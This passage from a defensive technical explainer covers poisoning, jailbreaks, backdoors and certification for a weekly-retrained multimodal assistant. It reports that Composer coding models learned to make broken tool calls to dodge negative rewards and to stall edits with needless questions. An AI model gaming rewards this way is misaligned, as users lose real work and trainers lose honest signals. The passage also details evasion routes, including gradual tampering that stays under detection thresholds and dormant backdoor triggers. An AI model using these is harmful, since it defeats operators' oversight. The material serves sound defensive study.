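An attacker who knows the model will put the whole budget into the direction where errors move the weights most. Under simplifying assumptions, the sensitivity of direction j is

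γⱼ / ( n(λⱼ + γⱼ)² )

n is the number of examples, γⱼ measures how strongly the new data represents direction j, and λⱼ is the penalty on moving in that direction. A poorly represented direction is the easiest to disturb because there is little correct data to outweigh the errors.

Take n = 1 and two directions with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 4. Without penalties, their sensitivities are 1 and 0.25, so the attacker concentrates entirely on direction 1. If the defender raises λ₁ to 1, both sensitivities become 0.25, and the most damage the attacker can do in this update falls by three quarters. But the model then moves only half as far in direction 1, even when the data is honest. The full method balances this reduced movement against the attacker's gain, and selects a "protected set" of directions whose sensitivities it makes equal.

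Under the standard penalties, the weakest direction alone determines how fast the damage from the attack shrinks. With the new penalties, the rate depends on a weighted combination of all the protected directions. Hu and Duan prove this improvement only for a special case in which the protected set never changes. In a simulation without the special case's assumptions, using eight features and ten tasks, the defence also reduced error faster than elastic weight consolidation.

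### The tests on CIFAR

The experiments used 50,000 training pictures each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and divided each set at random into 100 tasks of 500 pictures. For CIFAR-100, a frozen network turned each picture into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on top of it learned. For CIFAR-10, a small network learned from scratch, so this test went beyond the linear theory.

Hu and Duan first poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks with shifted data. Task-to-task verification detected every attack on both collections. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The replay method iCaRL and elastic weight consolidation without the defence both learned more slowly. The attacks barely showed in the undefended model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, so an operator who watched only that figure could easily have missed them.

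Ten detections out of ten is a good result, but the 95% Wilson interval extends down to 72%. The CIFAR-100 attack was also crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every picture in the task. By the paper's measure, the attack's squared size was 38.4 million per task, compared with a budget of 2,000 in the later test of frequent attacks. To do this, an attacker would need access to the data after the encoder had processed it. The test doesn't show whether the method would detect a few dozen tampered photographs.

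The experiments also differ from the theory. The CIFAR-100 attack changed features, while the proof covers only labels. The tested algorithm replaced the proved threshold with a rule of thumb that flags a score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This rule has no stated probability of a false alarm, and an attacker who increased the tampering gradually might raise the average and stay under the limit. The attacked tasks were chosen at random, which gives only about a 7% chance of three in a row, so the experiments probably didn't test the weakness described above.

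In the test of frequent attacks, where the attacker could add noise to every task, the second defence sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100. iCaRL, the replay method, had done better than elastic weight consolidation when ten tasks were poisoned, probably because its stored examples were mostly clean, but it did much worse when every task was attacked. Hu and Duan leave a theory of poisoned replay for future work, so the warehouse's buffer has no comparable guarantee.

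### Certifying an answer by taking a vote

Proofs for multimodal models usually assume instead that the weights are fixed and the attacker changes an input. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a model's answer by repeatedly giving the model small random samples of each input and taking the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few pieces of each input, most samples won't contain any of them, so the model's answers to those samples can't change.

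Let s be the probability that a sample contains nothing the attacker changed. At most a share 1 − s of the votes can then change. In the worst case they all move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that share. Apart from tiny rounding corrections, the answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − s)

where p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's.

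Suppose the warehouse divides a photograph into 100 tiles and a voice note into 50 slices. Each sample contains five random tiles and five random slices. After allowing for chance, "repack" has at least 75% of the votes and "accept" has at most 20%, so "repack" leads by at least 55 percentage points.

| Tiles changed | Slices changed | Samples without tampering | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 10 points |
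| 2 | 1 | 81% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2 | 66% | 69 points |

The certificate covers the attacks in the first two rows but not the third. In those two, it holds whatever the attacker prints on the tiles or says in the slice, even if no one has thought of the attack before. If fewer than half the samples are free of tampering, even a unanimous vote can't provide a certificate.

The third row doesn't mean that such an attack would work. It means only that this method can't rule one out.

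### MMCert in practice

Wang and colleagues tested a model that recognizes emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Their method samples the two modalities separately, taking 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames each time. With up to eight frames changed in each modality, it guaranteed the right answer for more than 40% of the test clips. An older method that samples from one combined list guaranteed none, partly because its samples were more likely to include something the attacker had changed (46% against 39%).

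With ten frames changed in each modality, the 40% fell to zero. We can learn little about the model from this drop, because the experiment took only 100 samples per clip, too few for any clip to pass. With eight emotions to choose from and a strict confidence level, even 100 identical votes show only that the winning emotion's true share is at least 91%, but a clip needs a lead of 93 points to pass with ten changed frames in each modality. More samples would have let some clips pass, but would have taken more computation.

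The number of audio frames matches 3.6 seconds of sound at 22,050 readings a second. If each frame is one reading, eight frames last less than half a millisecond. A person who speaks near a worker's microphone changes thousands of frames, so this certificate would not protect against a spoken instruction.

Attacks that only add or delete frames are easier to withstand. With ten frames per modality, the method still guaranteed more than 40% of answers against additions and more than 60% against deletions. In a second experiment, on finding the road in colour and depth images, the method worked better when it took fewer pieces from the input that the attacker could change more. The warehouse might therefore sample less of the photograph, which suppliers can influence through labels, and more of the voice note.

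### Small changes to pictures and words together

MMCert can't certify an answer against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because every sample would contain some tampering. Randomized smoothing covers this case. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, with standard deviation σ, and takes a vote on the answers. If the winner's share is p, and p is above one half, no change smaller in total than

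R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies this idea to classifiers built from models that connect pictures and text.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 336 by 336 pixel colour picture with values from 0 to 1, alters each value by about half of one of the 255 brightness steps. If the change is concentrated in one place, R allows little more than a single colour value to go from darkest to brightest, so a sticker would easily exceed it.

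Certifying pictures and text separately doesn't protect a system against changes to both at once. Suppose a safety filter flags a picture-text pair if at least half of its noisy copies look harmful, and for one harmful pair 90% do. A permitted change to the picture alone might lower this to 60%, and so might a permitted change to the text alone. Each certificate is valid on its own, but both changes together could lower the share to 30%, and the filter would miss the pair.

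Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a joint certificate for this situation in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds noise to the picture, randomly replaces tokens in the part of the text where an attacker might add some, and calculates the worst combination of changes. This calculation is awkward for text alone because the worst case moves in jumps as tokens change. The noise in the picture smooths out the jumps, so a computer can find the worst case by solving one equation for each possible change to the text.

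They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 pairs in which the text and image each passed alone but failed together. The table gives average certified limits for the 100 examples that at least one method could certify.

| Method | Total change to the picture | Tokens added to the text |
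|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Smoothing the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Smoothing both | 3.76, with one token added | 3.07 |

Joint protection was therefore only slightly weaker than separate protection, but the limits are small. Three tokens are only a few words, while a persuasive jailbreak may be several sentences long. The method could certify almost nothing when five or more tokens were added. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average limit fell to 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two words is often enough to make a harmful pair harmless.

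The filter's threshold also makes the certificates look stronger than they would for an ordinary majority vote. The filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046% (about one in 22,000) of its noisy copies look unsafe. A harmful pair easily stays above such a low threshold, but a harmless one may exceed it too. The 10,000 copies used for each certificate are too few to confirm that a harmless pair is below the threshold. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less useful on ordinary inputs.

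A full certificate took about 500 seconds per pair on one powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 500 inspections a week would take about 69 hours. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

Delattre and colleagues also tried a sampling method like MMCert on their memes, and it certified none of them. The harm in these memes depends on how the words and the picture fit together, and a small sample of each may lose that connection. In the emotion test, by contrast, a few frames could still show an angry face. A method may therefore fail when the meaning is split between inputs, even if it works when they repeat the same evidence.

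### Why open-ended answers are harder

All these methods count votes for a fixed set of answers, but a chat assistant can phrase the same answer in many ways. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. A hundred noisy copies of a photograph might produce a hundred different sentences, and no sentence would win the vote even if they all meant "repack".

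Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, get around this by having a second model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or group those that mean the same. The vote then counts classes instead of sentences. If the second model is wrong with probability e, and a share q of its verdicts favour one class, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

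This is the earlier correction for a judge's mistakes, with equal error rates in both directions. Seferis and colleagues prove that under this assumption, q is a lower limit for p whenever q is above one half and e is below one half.

The result can fail when a judge makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, as real judges do. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones. If 60% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge will call 58% of all answers harmless: the 40% that are harmless, plus 18% that are harmful. The system could then certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful. A tester has to measure the two error rates separately before relying on such a certificate.

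The experiment used LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the judge, and combined harmful requests with pictures that an attacker might alter. For some requests, the method could certify that small changes to the picture wouldn't make most of the answers harmful. For at least one, it couldn't certify anything, because most of the answers were already harmful without an attack. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 halved the size of the change it could certify, but took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 1.6 for an ordinary answer. The text of the request stayed fixed, so these certificates don't cover jailbreaks that change the wording.

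Even a correct certificate of harmlessness doesn't cover wrong answers that look inoffensive, such as a description of a crushed carton as intact. Grouping answers by meaning would come closer to what the warehouse needs, but it depends on the judge distinguishing "one corner is slightly soft" from "one corner is crushed".

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image encoder instead of the answer. They average the encoder's vectors over many noisy copies of a picture. If S is a score from 0 to 1 for how little the noise alone changes the vector, and an attacker changes the picture by at most ε in total, the cosine between the averaged vector for the altered picture and the original vector is at least

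2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

With S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the cosine is at least 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction. The guarantee extends to systems that choose an answer by comparing such vectors, for example to find the caption closest to a picture, but not to text that a language model generates. The proof doesn't limit how much the remaining difference can change the language model's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* likewise describes certification of the whole path from combined inputs to generated text as still "challenging".

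Certifying the encoder suits a system that keeps learning, because a certificate for the encoder's response to a photograph stays valid however much the rest of the model changes, as long as the company keeps the encoder frozen. A certificate for the assistant's final answer, like a clean scan, is valid only until the next Sunday update.

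## Automating tests of a system that keeps changing

A company that retrains its model every Sunday has to repeat its security tests every week, which is practical only if software runs most of them. The search loops described earlier work well for testing prompts on a fixed model, because the judge returns a score within seconds. Searching for harmful training data is much slower, because each attempt requires updating the model and the harm may not appear until several updates later. A pass also applies only to the version that the testers tried.

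### What a search for harmful batches costs

Suppose one update of the warehouse assistant takes two hours on one graphics processor. Sending 1,000 attack prompts to the current version involves no training, so one machine could finish in under three hours at ten seconds per prompt. Trying 1,000 tampered batches means running 1,000 updates, which takes 2,000 hours of processor time. To finish before the next Sunday, the company would need 12 processors running day and night.

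This budget covers only harm that appears immediately. If the testers follow every copy through four more clean updates, the total rises to 10,000 GPU-hours, and using three random seeds per batch raises it to 30,000. Improving a batch ten times also takes 20 hours, whereas a generator can improve a prompt ten times in under two minutes. The search space is far larger too, because an attacker can pick ten of a week's 500 cases in about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways before deciding how to alter them.

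A small copy of the model makes the search practical. If each update to the copy takes 0.02 GPU-hours, or just over a minute on one GPU, testers can follow 1,000 batches through five updates each in 100 GPU-hours. They can then try the ten most harmful batches and ten random ones on full-size copies, which takes another 200 GPU-hours. If the random batches damage the full-size assistant as much as the supposedly worst ones do, the small model isn't a useful guide. BrainWash's single-step approximation would take even less compute, but it reveals little about harm that appears weeks later.

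### Tools that automate part of the work

A search of arXiv found no tool that generates poisoned training batches, updates a model on them and measures the harm. The closest was *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), which presents CEMMA. Its attacker searches for jailbreaks that work on the current version of a multimodal model and stores them in an archive. The defender then trains on the archive, mixed with harmless examples, and the attacker starts again on the new version. CEMMA therefore tests each new version of the model, but it searches for harmful prompts, not poisoned training data. The archive also adds a risk, because anyone who can write to it can influence the next update.

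Other software automates the decision to release a retrained model. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical AI. After each round of training, it tests the new model on a fixed set of patients and checks whether the new data differs from the old. It then approves the model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be at risk.

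The researchers tried AEGIS on 11 successive versions of a model that predicts sepsis. It approved the first six, which were trained on real data from one hospital. For the last version, the researchers corrupted the labels and measurements in a batch of 25,000 records. AEGIS rejected that version after its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) fell from 0.82 to 0.43. AEGIS also raised an alarm about the older model, which had performed poorly on the same corrupted batch. In a real attack, that alarm could mislead the operator, because wrong labels make even a sound model look bad.

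In a separate test, the part of AEGIS that checks for unusual data raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital and detected every batch of at least 500 patients from a different one. But it examines only the inputs, so a bribed warehouse worker who confirmed wrong answers on ordinary photographs wouldn't set it off. Afdideh and colleagues also describe their thresholds as illustrative. They engineered most of the failures in the sepsis test to produce a particular decision, so the test shows that the rules work as written but doesn't show that they would catch an attacker.

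A company would have to write its own software to connect such tools with a scanner and run them after every update.

### Repeating old tests and adding new ones

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. Cursor, which makes the code editor mentioned earlier, says it has retrained its coding agent, Composer, on billions of tokens from user interactions in cycles of about five hours. Before releasing a version, the company runs tests to look for significant regressions. Such tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that models in production learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

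The collection of tests should therefore grow. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, propose keeping every confirmed attack and a set of harmless requests. Each new version of a filter would have to block all the attacks and pass all the harmless requests. Their prototype uses the proof software Lean to check this requirement for some of garak's attacks. If a model's answers vary, the company also has to state what failure rate it will accept.

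They also prove when finding and repairing faults is enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testers have at least a chance ε of finding each unrepaired one in every round, and every repair works and lasts. Then

P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

If the company has a 5% chance of repairing each of 1,000 attacks in a weekly round, it would need 194 weeks to be 95% sure of having repaired them all. Repairing whole families of attacks at once is faster. If testers try one random attack per round, they need about 7,485 rounds on average to repair 1,000 attacks separately, but about 72 if the attacks form 20 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family.

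For a system that keeps learning, the doubtful assumption is that repairs last. If each repaired fault has a chance ρ of returning with every update, the share of faults open at any time settles at

ρ / (ρ + ε)

With ρ at 1% and ε at 5%, about 17% of the faults remain open however long the company keeps testing. Regression tests lower ρ by catching returning faults before release.

The company also needs new attacks, because a model can pass a familiar list of attacks and still fail on a slight variation of one. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI's automated attacker worked through ten tasks in one internal exercise, choosing which to attack next and using what it learned from earlier attempts. The warehouse could run a similar attacker every month, starting from what worked on earlier versions. Even a strong prompt attacker would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger it never tried.

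Testers could also simulate poisoning on small copies of the model each month and repeat a few batches at full size. The results would cover only the kinds of tampering that the testers imitate. The company also cannot rely on data-cleaning software to remove the rest because, as Pawlak and colleagues point out, most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. A sole supplier's tampered photographs might make up most of that week's training data for one category, and the clean photographs would then be the outliers.

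Not every test has to run every week. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates fixed-date reviews from continuous monitoring, scheduled attacks and reassessment after particular events. It asks evaluators to record what would invalidate each result. For the warehouse, a new encoder should invalidate the results of every image test, but a change to the payments software need not. *R-BED* offers its schedules as suggestions and treats the benefit of its way of allocating monitoring as a hypothesis.

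### Releasing gradually and going back

Releasing a new version gradually limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The warehouse might use the new version for 5% of its inspections, about 25 a week, and the old version for the rest. This protects most deliveries but provides little information about how often the new version fails. If it makes a serious mistake in 1% of inspections, there is only a 22% chance of seeing at least one in a week.

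Running the new version on all 500 deliveries, while workers see only the old version's answers, raises that chance to over 99%. Someone still has to review the cases where the two versions disagree. A backdoor would stay hidden unless its trigger appeared that week, and an attacker could wait to use the trigger until the new version was fully in use.

The company should decide in advance what will stop a release or make it return to an earlier version, since people under pressure to keep deliveries moving will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Its rules might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

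| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on any kind of damage falls below 80% | Block the release |
| Any result is more than 3 points below its value at launch | A person reviews the update before release |
| A repaired attack works again | Block the release until the repair holds |
| The new version accepts more than 2% of deliveries that the old one would send back | Restore the old version, then investigate |
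| Someone finds tampered training data | Restore the last version from before the tampering |

To avoid constant false alarms, the company has to set such thresholds by measuring how much its results vary between clean updates.

Restoring the weights alone would leave tampered cases in the replay buffer, and the next Sunday's update could train on them again. So the company has to save the buffer and the stored notes with each version. It should also keep versions for a long time, because last week's won't help if the tampering happened two months ago. With 52 weekly versions and a test that reveals the fault, the testers can find the update that introduced it in about six steps, by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. This works only if the fault stays visible once it appears. A backdoor that was dormant for a few weeks could lead them to the wrong update.

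### Drift that stays under every threshold

Suppose the company compares each version with the previous one and reviews any drop in accuracy of more than one point. An attacker who lowers the assistant's accuracy by 0.4 points a week would never trigger a review, yet accuracy would fall by about 21 points in a year. Task-to-task verification has a similar weakness because it checks for a jump between updates.

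Comparing each version with a fixed reference works better. With a tolerance of three points from the launch version, the same attacker would trigger a review in the eighth week. AEGIS includes a rule like this. Its seventh retrained sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.702, well above the minimum for approval, but AEGIS sent it for review because that was more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723. AEGIS then approved the next model, although its sensitivity was even lower, at 0.697, so the decision evidently depended on more than the distance from the reference. Anyone adopting such rules should first test them on a slow decline.

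A fixed reference also becomes outdated when the warehouse changes its products or cameras. The company then has to choose a new one, and every reset permits another three points of drift. Keeping results from all the old references would make a long decline visible, but it wouldn't reveal the loss of a skill that no test covers.

### What NIST's proof supports

In June 2026 NIST announced that a mathematical proof supports replacing "one and done" security with constant monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, contains the proof. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

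Vassilev assumes that a company's policy forbids some prompts. The number of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. A checker represents the company's guardrails. It accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that, for any checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker will accept. Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

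The unprovable statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and print it. This program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant. For large n, that is fewer than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker confirmed, so the checker can never confirm it.

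That is a limit on proving how long a program must be, but a filter doesn't need to know this to block a prompt. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, and the theorem would still apply to it, so the theorem doesn't show that some prompt will get through. The version for prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the checker fails to prove a false statement, which is not a weakness. Vassilev's conclusion may well hold for every filter that lets useful requests through, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful jailbreaks.

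Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to updated guardrails as much as to the original ones. The paper says only that adding rules against newly found prompts "may be effective". NIST's announcement recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is an economic argument and doesn't follow from the theorem.

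Majumdar and Chavan supply a model of that argument. In it, an attacker gives up if

mμ ≥ vr / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds faults before an attack and μ is the rate of repair after one. An exploit is worth v to the attacker per unit of time, r is how quickly the attacker's effort finds exploits, and c is the cost of that effort. If the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates are 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates makes attacking pointless. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why fast rollback can partly make up for slow discovery.

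All of this concerns updates that the defender controls. The theorem covers attacks through prompts, not attacks by someone who supplies the data for an update. Adding a filter rule after a red team's report is very different from retraining on a week of cases that suppliers helped to create. More frequent retraining gives a poisoner more chances and leaves less time for tests. The warehouse could therefore follow NIST's advice by searching constantly and patching its filters quickly, but retrain less often if it can't test a batch every week.

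*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a better argument for continued monitoring. It considers an attacker who makes the system look normal during testing, sees when the tester issues an irrevocable certificate, and still has access afterwards. A finite test can't rule out later harm from this attacker. The paper's monitoring method requires trustworthy reports of outcomes and permanent shutdown after an alarm, and it doesn't cover irreversible harm before the alarm. In the warehouse, reports of outcomes come from workers' confirmations, so a bribed worker could undermine the monitoring as well as the training.

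### Legal rules on planned changes

The EU's AI Act places its main testing duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. The warehouse assistant probably isn't one, but it could become one if the company used it to decide which workers to promote. Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, explains that this is a change the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

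Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them at that time. CERRE points out that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but it isn't clear how far routine retraining can go. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

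A planned change to one system can also make another perform worse. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk gets an update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. A separate warning system uses those risk scores to set its alarm thresholds, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

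Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later inputs. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The warehouse has such a loop, because the assistant helps create its own training labels. The same article requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify how often to test.

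These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, citing late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements for assessment. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the listed high-risk uses now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law take effect on 2 August 2028. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

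The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. According to Healthcare Dive, the 2024 version of this guidance said that each change should be specific and testable, and that the maker should state whether updates are automatic or manual.

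Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. The developers also checked that it performed no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. The update was a planned improvement to an otherwise fixed model, not unsupervised learning from each day's cases. Afdideh and colleagues say that AI medical devices on the market are generally locked after approval.

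According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, European device makers often stop updating their AI after release because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment. The proposed reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones, but these cover only changes that a company can foresee.

A malicious update could comply with an approved plan. If the plan permits weekly retraining as long as accuracy stays above 90%, an update containing a backdoor can still qualify. To protect against poisoning, the plan would have to specify where the training data may come from and which security tests every version must pass.
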